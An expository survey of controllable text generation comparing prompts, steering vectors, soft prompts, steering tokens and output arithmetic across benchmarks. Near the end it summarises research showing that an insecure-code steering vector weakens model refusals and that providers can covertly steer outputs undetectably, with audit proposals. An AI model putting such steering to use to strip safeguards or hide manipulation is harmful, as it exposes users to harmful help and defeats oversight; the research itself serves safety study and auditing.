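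All the systems were less accurate when a text had to match both a sentiment and a topic. Prior CTG matched both in 53.9% of its texts, PPLM in 51.9%, LLaMa2 in 48.4% and Falcon in 29.3%. The paper's discussion names PPLM as the leader, but its results table puts Prior CTG first. Many earlier papers instead averaged the separate sentiment and topic accuracies, which would raise Prior CTG's score to 75.2%.

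Under majority voting, Prior CTG's topic accuracy fell from 82.7% to 64.9% when it also had to control sentiment. LLaMa2's topic accuracy hardly changed, going from 56.0% to 55.7%, and its sentiment accuracy fell only from 89.1% to 87.6%. Prompted LLaMa2 could therefore follow two requests almost as well as one, and its combined score was low mainly because it was already poor at controlling topic alone.

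A specialised system won most clearly on keywords. C BART, a model trained to insert given words and revise the text around them, included all four requested words every time. LLaMa2 included at least one of the words in 89.8% of its texts but all four in only 27.6%.

Lorandi and Belz could compare their results with the original papers for six of the systems. Five of the eight scores were lower in the rerun and three were higher. BOLT's sentiment accuracy fell from 80.1% to 64.9%, while CAT-PAW's topic accuracy rose from 49.1% to 76.5%. The correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.31, which they present as a sign that published results can be misleading. Without DExperts' score, however, the correlation rises to about 0.74. The remaining seven scores are too few for a firm estimate, but they suggest that the published results gave some indication of which systems were better.

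### Broad aims and exact words

Sentiment and topic are broad attributes that a text can express in many ways. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that tests whether control also works for narrower requests. It covers language features, sentiment and personality, each at three levels of detail. For personality, the broadest level might be to express autonomy. The second level specifies how, such as by presenting decisions as the speaker's own, and the third requires an exact word, "self-authored". Other exact targets include "hooray" and "(i.e.,".

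Each of the three areas has eight concepts at each level, for 72 in all. Every concept has 70 questions for training, 30 for testing and 5 for choosing settings, which makes 7,560 questions across all concepts. Each question comes with one answer that shows the concept and another that doesn't, and the two differ in as few words as possible. Xu and colleagues generated this material with a language model and had people check it.

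They tested prompts and steering vectors on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Another language model graded each response from 0 to 4 on the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean of these three grades. The table gives the averages over the three areas for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

| Control | Broad aim | Manner | Exact words | Overall |
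|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| RePS vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |

(These averages come from the paper's detailed results. Its discussion gives slightly lower ones for the vectors, including a fall from 2.76 to 0.07 for difference of means.)

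For broad aims, the methods performed almost equally well. The vectors made the concept more noticeable, with an average concept grade of 3.02 for difference of means and 2.66 for the prompt without examples, but they also did more damage to the rest of the response, which cancelled out this advantage. Prompting won the overall comparison because it scored about 3 at every level of specificity, while the vectors did worse as the requests became more specific.

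Xu and colleagues relate the decline to a theory from cognitive science that puts goals, strategies and concrete actions at different levels. A simpler explanation is that a fixed vector pushes in the same direction at every token. That suits a tone, which should be present throughout, but an exact phrase has to appear in a particular place and then stop. RePS did better than difference of means on exact words, perhaps because its training directly rewards responses that contain them. But on the other two models, its score for exact words was only about 1.

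Adding three suitable examples to the prompt raised its overall score from 2.90 to 3.24 on Qwen 2.5 and from 2.90 to 3.35 on Llama 3.1, but made little difference on Gemma. Adding more examples helped little with broad aims and sometimes made exact wording worse, possibly because the model copied incidental details from the examples.

SteerEval requires one word or phrase instead of four and tests newer models, which may explain why they succeeded with exact words while LLaMa2 had difficulty with keywords. Success with a phrase does not carry over to numbers. In the LingGen comparison, a prompted 70-billion-parameter model matched numerical targets less closely than a model with no control.

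### Model size

The 2025 benchmark AxBench shows how much model size can change the comparison. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on two sizes of Gemma 2 and gave the trained methods up to 144 examples per concept. The table shows scores on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, averaged over the two layers tested in each model.

| Control | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
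| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

LoReFT resembles LoRA but trains small changes to the hidden states instead of the weights. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction used both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. On the smaller model, prompting scored about the same as LoReFT and slightly higher than ReFT-r1. On the larger model, prompting scored well above all the other methods, mainly because its score rose by half while most of the others barely changed. The later RePS vectors scored 0.89 on the larger model, closing only part of this gap.

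*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) also found that prompting gained on steering as models grew. It tested 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on summaries of chat conversations, news stories and scientific papers. Either a phrase added to the prompt or a difference-of-means steering vector was used to change a summary's topic, sentiment, reading level or toxicity. Steering generally gave stronger control than prompting on small models. Both methods improved with size, but prompting improved more, and the two were about equal on larger models.

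The most likely reason is that larger models follow instructions better. In this study, asking for a particular topic had little effect on the 1-billion-parameter Llama but worked on the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions. Larger models could also be steered more strongly before their text deteriorated, which explains why steering improved too.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and all are open because hidden-state steering requires access to a model's internals. If the trend continues, prompting should do even better on today's strongest models, but the experiments don't test that.

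### Steering strength

Steering did much better against prompting in Braun and colleagues' summarisation study than in AxBench, even though both used difference-of-means vectors. One reason is that the summarisation study tested sentiment and reading level, which are as broad as SteerEval's easiest targets. Another is that it reported control separately from text quality, so a method can win on control simply by steering harder, while AxBench combines the two in one score.

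The table shows this for news summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Sentiment runs from −1 to 1, and reading level is an estimated US school grade. The sentiment results come from prompts and vectors meant to make the text more positive, and the reading-level results come from separate ones meant to make it simpler.

| Control | Sentiment | School grade |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 | 12.6 |
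| Prompt for the attribute | 0.27 | 10.4 |
| Vector at strength 1 | 0.20 | 10.2 |
| Vector at strength 2 | 0.79 | 11.1 |

At strength 1, the sentiment vector was about as effective as the prompt. At strength 2, it made the text far more positive than the prompt did, but the simplification vector no longer simplified the text as well because the writing had begun to break down. In a separate check on summaries steered for reading level, a language model rated fluency at 0.98 without steering, 0.93 at strength 1 and 0.45 at strength 2. Faithfulness to the source fell from 0.93 without steering to 0.69 at strength 2. The prompts had almost no effect on quality.

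Some of the damage consists of invented facts, which a fluency score would miss. One news story reported criticism of the airline Finnair for its statements about flying over Ukraine. When the researchers steered the summary towards positive sentiment at strength 1.5, it said the airline "was praised" for reassuring passengers. That summary would score well on sentiment, and a reader who hadn't seen the original story would have no reason to doubt it.

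Toxicity barely increased until the steering strength exceeded about 2, and by then the output was often just a string of offensive words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training. Testing only toxicity would have made steering vectors look almost ineffective.

Using a prompt and a vector together gave the best balance of control and quality. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, a vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by half a point. With a matching prompt, it needed a strength of only 0.5, which does little harm to the text. When the vector was switched off at tokens where the hidden state already showed the attribute strongly enough, the text suffered less but control weakened, much as it would if the strength were reduced.

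### The judge and the choice of concepts

The low scores for sparse autoencoders in AxBench depend partly on which concepts Wu and colleagues chose. They took the concepts from automatic descriptions of autoencoder features, and they acknowledge that these descriptions often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. If a description is wrong, steering with the feature fails the test even when it changes the text clearly and consistently.

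Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore looked for better labels. They took posts that users of 11 question-and-answer forums had tagged with subjects such as baseball, and checked which features were active in posts with each tag. They discarded rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with those features and scored the text as in AxBench.

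For several forums, the features scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA and far above the original result for autoencoders. When the researchers repeated the test with 100 random features and their old labels, the scores were about as low as AxBench's, so the new labels and the selection of features account for most of the improvement. The researchers also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. They describe this as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues say they also chose a strength for each concept.

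It doesn't follow that autoencoders are as good as LoRA. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the new autoencoder scores come from forum tags, which are simpler. Prompts also scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts, and they still beat the autoencoder features. The method also starts with the features that best match some tag, whereas a user usually starts with an attribute and may find that no feature matches it.

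Features that detect a concept well don't necessarily steer well. When Wu and colleagues used their own training examples to choose the autoencoder's features by detection, its detection score rose from 0.70 to 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its steering score fell slightly. A linear classifier had a similar gap, scoring 0.94 on detection but only 0.10 on steering.

The language model that grades the responses is another source of error. Jørgensen and Hansen found several responses that received a concept grade of 0 even though they were clearly about the requested concept or something very close to it. Because AxBench uses a harmonic mean, one such mistake reduces the whole score to zero. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher grades than the language model, but there was no clear sign that the model favoured one control method over another. SteerEval could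 have used a text search to check for the exact words it required, and the language model to judge only the rest of the response.

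## How easily can controls be added and combined?

Prompting did well on the newer benchmarks and is also the easiest control to extend, because adding an attribute only requires adding a sentence to the prompt. The other methods need examples, training or access to the model's internals for each new attribute.

### The cost of one new attribute

The table compares what each kind of control needs. The times for PPLM and GeDi come from the test by Krause and colleagues.

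| Control | Examples | Training | Access during use | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | None | None | Text only | Almost none |
| Control code or numerical attribute | Many labelled texts | The language model's weights | The retrained model | Almost none |
| Classifier feedback (PPLM) | Labelled texts or a word list | A small classifier, or none | Hidden states and gradients | About 50 times the plain model's time |
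| Reweighted output (GeDi) | Labelled texts | A small language model | Output probabilities | About 60% more |
| Steering vector | Texts with and without the attribute | None for a difference of means | Hidden states | One vector addition |
| Soft prompt | Texts with the attribute | The prompt's vectors, using gradients | Input vectors or attention layers | A few more positions to attend to |

Control codes and numerical attributes are the hardest to extend because each addition to a list such as LingGen's 40 attributes requires more training.

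Steering vectors are easy to compute. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) used only 260 sentences per language to make vectors that switch a model's replies from English to another language. However, someone still has to find a layer and a strength for each vector. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tried whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers for every attribute, then searched near the best strength in steps of 0.1.

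Most of these options are unavailable when a company offers a model only through an API, which accepts and returns text. The hidden states stay on the company's servers, and users can't type a soft prompt because its vectors don't correspond to words. Subbiah and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write their test questions but had to use open Qwen and Llama models for steering. If an API returns only text, users can control the output only through the prompt. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which allowed Liu and colleagues to apply DExperts to GPT-3.

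### Why combined controls interfere

Attributes that rarely occur together in the training data are hard to combine. *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports that, with trained prefixes, 93.5% of texts were about business when that was the only request. When the text also had to be positive and non-toxic, only 41.7% were. When the sentiment had to be negative instead of positive, 79.2% were, probably because business news is more often negative. GeDi's accuracy on business fell from 75.7% to 54.3% when the text had to be positive.

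Gu and colleagues blame the failure on averaging. A prefix for one attribute represents the centre of the texts that have it, and combining two prefixes leads to a point between the two centres. Suppose texts lie on a line, with nine positive texts at 0 and one at 10, and nine business texts at 6 and one at 10. The averages are 1 and 6.4, and their midpoint is 3.7, where there are no texts of either kind. The two kinds occur together only at 10.

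Their method searches for such places. It encodes the training texts as vectors, starts from a candidate point, finds the 200 nearest texts with each attribute, and moves to the average of those texts. It repeats this several times, then converts the final point into a prefix. This raised accuracy on positive business texts to 91.7%. When the search used 5,000 neighbours instead of 200, it was in effect averaging the centres again, and the advantage disappeared.

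Steering vectors can interfere because their directions overlap. If two vectors have length 1 and c is the cosine of the angle between them, the push that their sum gives along the first vector is

$$(v_1 + v_2) \cdot v_1 = 1 + c$$

*ORBIT* measured a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for concise and expert tones in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so adding both leaves 55% of the intended push towards each tone. Casual and empathetic tones had a cosine of 0.46, so adding their vectors gives 146% of the intended push towards each. Vectors also differ in length, by up to 2.8 times at one layer, and the longer one dominates the sum.

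ORBIT rotates the hidden state instead of adding to it. It changes only the part of the hidden state that lies in the small subspace containing all the attributes' directions. It measures how strongly this part points away from each attribute, uses these amounts as weights to combine the attributes' directions into a target direction, and rotates the part to that direction without changing its length. For two attributes at right angles, this turns a hidden state of (−3, −4) into (3, 4). If a token's hidden state already points toward every attribute, ORBIT leaves it unchanged.

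With personality traits such as humour and empathy, ordinary vectors raised the average trait score from 1.43 to 2.69 out of 10 for one trait, but only from 1.92 to 2.33 for three at once. ORBIT reached 3.99 for one trait and 3.75 for three. Its advantage was much smaller with three conversational tones, 5.79 against 5.49. ORBIT acts at every layer, while the ordinary vectors acted only at selected ones, so its use of rotation may not explain the whole difference.

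Removing the geometric overlap between steering vectors doesn't separate attributes that are mixed in the examples. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) placed vectors at right angles before adding them, but some interference remained. Warmth and sycophancy were hard to separate, apparently because some examples written to show one also showed the other.

Kang and colleagues chose attributes with little in common, language and conciseness, whose vectors were almost at right angles. They added each vector at the layer where it worked best alone, an early layer for language and a middle one for conciseness. Simply adding the vectors worked for many combinations, but all four models did better on average with a prompt that asked for a short answer in the target language.

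### Thirty-six vectors in realistic tasks

Subbiah and colleagues made 36 vectors for writing preferences, such as a formal tone, rhyme or the style of a screenplay. They made the vectors from answers to short general questions and tested them on 125 summaries and 100 emails. Even on short general questions, some vectors barely produced the intended feature or made the text incoherent. Vectors worked best for features that affect a whole response and that models often produce anyway, such as bullet points and formality. Rhyme and screenplay style were among the least successful.

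Many vectors had weaker effects in the new tasks, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and section headers transferred poorly in both models, while the effect of the tweet-style vector became stronger. The size of these changes is uncertain because a different language model graded the summaries and emails on a different scale.

Combining vectors worsened results even when the task stayed the same. A single vector scored about 76 out of 100 for the requested attribute on Qwen and 72 on Llama. The table shows the average score per attribute with two vectors active, followed by the text's coherence.

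| How the two vectors were combined | Qwen 2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed, then added | 46.8 / 36.8 | 56.5 / 56.0 |
| Added at different layers | 49.9 / 40.5 | 53.0 / 47.7 |
| Average of the tuned vectors | 45.4 / 47.9 | 52.3 / 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 36.5 / 97.0 | 46.2 / 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 56.4 / 75.9 | 49.2 / 87.6 |

The low coherence in the first two rows probably comes from the tuning. For each vector, Subbiah and colleagues had chosen the setting that gave the strongest attribute while keeping coherence at 75 or above, so combining two vectors can easily make the text incoherent.

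When four vectors were combined on the summaries and emails, most methods scored zero or less on a scale from −2 to 2, so the preferences were largely absent. Averaging kept the text coherent but weakened each vector. If n vectors of length 1 share a total strength α, each has a strength of α/n. At layer 20 of Qwen, α was 58, so each vector had a strength of 29 in a pair and 14.5 in a group of four. A higher α might restore some control, but users would have to retune it whenever they added an attribute.

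### Combinations missing from the training data

Searching for texts that have both attributes works only if such texts exist. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when they don't. Its benchmark, CompMCTG, divides all combinations of attributes into a seen set for training and an unseen set for testing. Every individual attribute in the unseen set also appears in the seen set. For example, a model might train on positive reviews by men and negative reviews by women, then have to write a negative review in a man's voice. Success on such requests is called compositional generalisation.

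CompMCTG uses four collections of reviews, each with 8 to 40 attribute combinations, and divides the combinations into seen and unseen sets in three ways. The easiest holds out one combination at a time. A harder one holds out half, chosen so that the two sets pair the attributes as differently as possible. The hardest keeps only enough combinations in the seen set for each attribute to appear at least once.

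In one of the hardest divisions, the training data contains negative reviews of films, hotels and tablets, but positive reviews only of cars, so nothing in it separates "positive" from "about cars". The model must still write a positive review of a film.

The table lists accuracy on seen combinations, then on unseen ones. Accuracy is the average over the attributes, so a positive review about the wrong product still gets half the credit.

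| Method | One held out | Half held out | Fewest seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-style control codes | 78.9% / 75.1% | 77.8% / 70.0% | 77.9% / 65.9% |
| Contrastive prefixes | 83.8% / 80.4% | 81.2% / 69.8% | 79.9% / 57.6% |
| Search for shared texts | 84.8% / 55.6% | 85.5% / 49.5% | 87.8% / 51.5% |
| FUDGE | 59.4% / 42.1% | 57.2% / 41.5% | 58.0% / 40.9% |
| PPLM | 41.1% / 40.6% | 42.3% / 39.6% | 43.1% / 40.2% |
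| ChatGPT with five examples | 56.6% / 49.2% | 57.1% / 49.8% | 56.6% / 49.5% |

Gu and colleagues' search method was the most accurate on seen combinations but lost about 30 points or more on unseen ones. When Zhong and colleagues plotted the texts it had encoded, the attributes overlapped only where training texts had both. Control codes and contrastive prefixes, which learn from several attributes at once, lost much less when only one combination was missing from training. PPLM's accuracy hardly fell, but it was low to begin with. The ChatGPT result comes from a 2023 model and is weak evidence about prompting today.

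Zhong and colleagues simulate unseen combinations of attributes during training to improve generalisation. They make a trial update on one batch of texts, then measure the loss on a second batch that recombines the same attributes. The real update reduces both losses, so it favours changes that also help with new combinations. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose in 94.4% of their comparisons, but never by more than 3.64 points. The method can't be used in the hardest division, which has too few combinations to recombine.

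### Steering tokens and a learned "and"

A soft prompt trained alone has a related problem, which is that the model has never processed it beside another soft prompt. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training an extra vector, the joining token, that is used only to combine others. Each behaviour, such as answering in Spanish, has its own input vector, called a steering token. A request for a short answer in Spanish consists of the user's question, the Spanish token, the joining token and the length token.

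The training uses distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions. Here both are the same frozen model, but the teacher receives a written instruction and the student receives a steering token:

1. Collect 50,000 questions for each behaviour, with answers written by a larger model that was told to follow the instruction.
2. Give the teacher the question and the instruction, using one of ten wordings at random. Give the student the question and the behaviour's token.
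3. Adjust the token to bring the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's throughout the answer.
4. Freeze the behaviour tokens. Give the teacher two instructions and the student two tokens with the joining token between them, and adjust only the joining token.

For a question x, an instruction I and a token b, the third step minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}\big(p(y \mid x, I)\,\|\,p(y \mid x, b)\big)$$

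over the tokens of the answer y. Both sets of logits are divided by 10 before the softmax, which makes the student learn from unlikely tokens too. If two tokens have logits of 10 and 0, for instance, the first one's probability falls from 0.99995 to 0.73.

A second loss keeps the joining token from becoming a copy of a behaviour token. It is the sum of the squared cosines between the joining token and each behaviour token, so it is lowest when the joining token is at right angles to all of them.

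Radevski and colleagues trained tokens for 15 behaviours: five languages, four length ranges, three capitalisation styles and three sentence counts. They left four of these behaviours out when training the joining token. An "unseen" pair or triple includes at least one of those four, so each of its behaviours has a trained token, but the joining token was not trained with all of them. All triples also differ from the joining token's training data, which contained only pairs.

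The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 satisfied every constraint, averaged over all orders of the behaviours.

| Control | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Seen triples | Unseen triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard activation steering | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 17.6% |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Tokens without a joining token | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% |
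| Tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 47.1% |
| Tokens with the joining token | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |
| Tokens and instructions together | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% |

Instructions need no training on pairs, yet they also did worse on the unseen pairs, so those pairs must be harder in themselves. German in title case, for example, is harder because German has its own rules for capitals. Comparing methods on the same combinations is therefore more useful. Adding the joining token to the plain tokens gained 15 points on unseen pairs and 26 on unseen triples.

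Standard activation steering failed almost completely, partly because a fixed direction can't track the number of words or sentences. The text it produced also scored only 1.1 out of 5 for quality, which suggests the vectors were too strong. The result provides little evidence about how well steering vectors combine for broad attributes such as tone.

The tokens alone beat instructions by more than one point on unseen pairs on only two of seven models from five families. Combining the tokens with instructions beat instructions alone on all seven, by 0.3 to 9.6 points on unseen pairs and by 2.4 to 12.7 on unseen triples, so the two methods evidently produce different errors.

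The order of the tokens still matters. On unseen triples with Qwen3-8B, accuracy differed by 25.5 points between the best and worst orders, compared with 18.1 for instructions and 15.2 for the two together. When a fourth constraint required the answer to be in JSON, the tokens alone did worse than instructions. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the tokens succeeded 53.5% of the time, instructions 64.4%, and both together 67.5%.

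These tests contradict *ORBIT*'s description of steering tokens as needing training for each combination. A new behaviour needs its own token, which the existing joining token can then combine with others. This has not been tested for attributes such as warmth or formality. Radevski and colleagues used only constraints that a program can check, which makes their scores reliable but leaves out the attributes most likely to overlap.

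### Adding and subtracting whole predictions

Controls can also meet at the output, where each one contributes a set of next-token probabilities. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, run a model several times with different prompts and combine the results in a formula. If run i gives the probabilities $Q_i$ and has the weight $\lambda_i$, the combined probability of a token x is

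$$P(x) \propto \prod_i Q_i(x)^{\lambda_i / \Lambda}, \qquad \Lambda = \sum_i \lambda_i$$

When the total weight Λ is positive, this P is the best compromise between the separate predictions in the sense that it minimises the weighted sum of its KL divergences from them.

A negative weight moves the text away from an attribute. In one example, the formula for a fairy tale is "child" minus 0.6 times "adult", and the published sample features a rainbow unicorn. Dividing each weight by the total, 0.4, gives exponents of 2.5 and −1.5 for the two prompts' word probabilities. Suppose the child prompt makes "unicorn" and "castle" equally likely, while the adult prompt makes "castle" three times as likely as "unicorn". The combination then makes "unicorn" $3^{1.5}$, or about 5.2, times as likely as "castle".

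Adding two very different attributes can produce bland text, because a word gets a high probability only if it is likely under both prompts. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore also offer a union, which takes the larger of the two probabilities for each word and rescales the results.

| Word | First prompt | Second prompt | Equal sum | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the first attribute | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
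| Neutral | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Typical of the second attribute | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The union can also make subtraction more precise by lowering the probabilities of only those words that an unwanted attribute makes more likely than usual. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's replies to toxic forum posts had an average toxicity of 0.288. Ordinary subtraction of a toxic prompt's predictions reduced this to 0.208, and subtracting the union reduced it to 0.201 with lower perplexity. Adding a toxicity classifier to the formula lowered it to 0.172.

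In formulas with three attributes, raising an attribute's weight generally strengthened it by a predictable amount, with little loss of fluency. This gives finer control than a phrase such as "slightly more formal". But Dekoninck and colleagues measured each attribute only as they varied its weight. They didn't measure how often all three were present, so these results can't be compared with those for steering tokens.

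The formulas need no training if every term is a prompt, but they need the model's output probabilities and more computation. On the chat version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, one run took 24.9 milliseconds per token, two took about 49, and four took 97. Speculative sampling, in which some terms propose several tokens and the others check them all at once, cut the four-run time to between 43 and 46 milliseconds.

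## Does a readable control show what the model is doing?

A formula such as "child" minus 0.6 times "adult" and a request for sixth-grade text are both easy to read, but neither shows how the model chooses its words. A control can be transparent in three separate ways: a person may be able to read the request, read the mechanism that carries it out, or check the result.

| Control | Readable request | Readable mechanism | Checkable result |
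|---|---|---|---|
| Control code, such as "Reviews" | Yes, though the name may not match what the model learned from that source | No | With a classifier or a human judge |
| Numerical attribute, such as 12 words per sentence | Yes, exactly | No | With a program |
| Instruction, such as "be polite" | Yes, but often vague | No | Depends on the wording |
| Steering vector | Only through its label and the examples behind it | Partly: the added vector is visible, but not what later layers do with it | Only against the label |
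| Soft prompt | No | No | Only if the developer states its purpose |
| Concept bottleneck | Yes | Partly: each concept's contribution to a word is visible | With a classifier or a human judge |

The attribute mainly determines whether anyone can check the result. A program can count the words in a reply, whichever method produced it, but can't settle whether the reply is warm. For every method, the mechanism is the hardest part to read. Even with a concept bottleneck such as Steerling-8B's, it remains unclear to what extent the named concepts cause the output.

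### When the request and the result are enough

A teacher might ask for a story at grade 6 and get one that a program measures at 6.1. The model still computed every word using hidden states that nobody has read. It may have used more common words, split long sentences, or left out the difficult part of the plot, and the teacher can't tell which from the number 6. So a readable input doesn't explain how the model produced the output, whether that input is a number, a control code or an instruction.

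The teacher may not need an explanation, though, because she already has a story that her class can read. An auditor can also check whether a clinic's leaflets follow a grade-6 rule without access to the model, by comparing the requested and measured grades of a thousand leaflets and reporting how often they differ. If a leaflet measures at grade 12, the auditor can tell whether the clinic requested the wrong grade or the system failed to follow a request for grade 6. With a soft prompt, the auditor can't make this comparison unless the developer also writes down what the prompt is for.

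This is a good defence of readable controls if the measure captures what the user cares about and the control doesn't change anything important that nobody measured. Even then, when the result doesn't match the request, someone who knows only those two things has little information about why.

### Obscure text with a low reading grade

The Flesch–Kincaid formula, a common way to estimate a text's US school grade, uses only the length of the sentences and the words:

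$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Here are two invented extracts from leaflets for patients.

| Text | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take this medicine in the morning after you have eaten breakfast." | 11 | 1.55 | 6.94 |
| "The bleb may leak. Do not let the shunt kink. If the cuff is wet, call the ward." | 6 | 1.00 | −1.45 |

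Nearly everyone would understand the first extract, but few patients would know what the "bleb" and "shunt" in the second are. The second still scores more than eight grades lower because its sentences are short and every word has one syllable. Splitting sentences can also make text harder to understand. "Do not drive, because the tablets make you sleepy" gets a lower grade as two sentences without "because", but the reader then has to work out the connection.

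Earlier sections described classifiers that gave high scores to broken text. Here the text may be grammatical and the program counts everything correctly, but the formula doesn't account for whether the reader knows the words. Asking a few patients to explain the leaflet in their own words would expose the problem, though it takes more work than running a formula.

### What else a steering vector changes

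A test of the requested attribute also misses changes in other behaviour. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such changes with a vector that came from a narrow programming task:

1. They fine-tuned a copy of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with insecure code.
2. They ran the original model and the copy on the same requests, without the answers, and averaged the difference between their hidden states.
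3. They added three times this vector to the original model's hidden states at four of its 64 layers, while it processed a prompt and for the next three generation steps.
4. They gave the steered model 613 harmful requests from two benchmarks, on subjects such as illegal goods, disinformation and financial harm.

GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was harmful and whether it was coherent. The table gives the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent. It also includes results for a second vector, which the researchers made the same way from secure code.

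| Version of the model | StrongREJECT (313 requests) | HEx-PHI (300 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| Steered with the insecure-code vector | 23.3% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 9.9% | 15.0% |
| Steered with the secure-code vector | 0% | 0% |

The rise from zero is large, and steering also increased harmful answers in the five other models tested, to as much as 62% in one 32-billion-parameter model. The small gap between steering and fine-tuning on StrongREJECT is less certain, because what appear to be the same settings gave 23.3% in the main comparison and 33.6% in a separate test of layers. Still, steering scored higher than fine-tuning on all six models. The steered answers also contained less stray programming material than the fine-tuned model's, so a reader had fewer signs that anything was wrong.

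"Emergent misalignment" originally referred to models that were fine-tuned on insecure code and then gave harmful answers to open-ended questions on unrelated subjects. Cao and colleagues instead used direct requests for harmful help, so their results mainly show that steering weakened the model's refusals. This is a serious finding, but a narrower one than their paper's title suggests.

The secure-code result suggests that the effect depends on how a developer makes the vector. But Cao and colleagues didn't rescale the two vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vector may simply have steered the model less strongly. In the secure-code rows, fine-tuning weakened refusals but the vector taken from the fine-tuned model did not, so a safety test of one can't replace a test of the other.

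In a separate test at layers 0 to 15, the share of coherent harmful answers was 0.3% at strength 1, 37.4% at strength 2.5 and 0% at strength 5. Only four of the 313 answers at strength 5 were coherent, so the 0% does not show a return to safety. Useless text can meet the target on this measure, as it can on the reading grade.

Vectors with more ordinary uses than the insecure-code vector can also have side effects, according to earlier studies that Cao and colleagues summarise. In one study, vectors that made a model answer in a structured format such as JSON, or refuse fewer harmless requests, also made it easier to jailbreak (talk out of its safety training). A developer who checked only that the output was valid JSON would have missed this. In another study, even random vectors weakened refusals. Models fine-tuned to follow control codes or numerical attributes also need testing for side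 effects, because the table shows that fine-tuning can weaken refusals too.

### Steering that users can't see

Users can't look for side effects of a vector if they don't know that the provider is using one. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, shows that they can't establish this from the output alone. Let P(w) be the probability that a model gives to the next token w, and Q(w) the probability that the provider wants. The provider can get exactly Q, as long as P gives some probability to every token that Q does, by changing each logit:

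$$\text{logit}'_w = \text{logit}_w + \log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

Suppose a model recommends each of two products with probability 0.5, and a sponsor pays to raise the first product's probability to 0.8. The provider adds log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 to the first product's logit and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 to the second's. Another company's model might recommend the first product 80% of the time without steering, because its training data contained more praise for it. An auditor who sees only the recommendations can't distinguish the two systems, no matter how many answers they collect.

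The auditor can still detect the preference. Camargo suggests asking for the same comparison with the brands in either order, many times and in different words. A consistent preference for one brand would be evidence about the whole system, but its source could be the training data, a hidden instruction, retrieved documents, a steering vector or a change to the logits. Auditors need inside information to tell these apart, and Camargo proposes that providers disclose:

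- a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, which changes if the weights do
- fingerprints of the steering, filtering and sampling policies in use
- a signed log of every change to those policies
- evidence from secure hardware that the declared system is the one running
- a review by independent auditors, who check that the settings match the stated policy.

Fingerprints let a provider keep the details confidential and still prove that nothing has changed since the audit. Camargo acknowledges that they don't show that a policy is fair. Given the results on side effects, the auditors should also test the complete steered system on behaviour the steering was not meant to affect.

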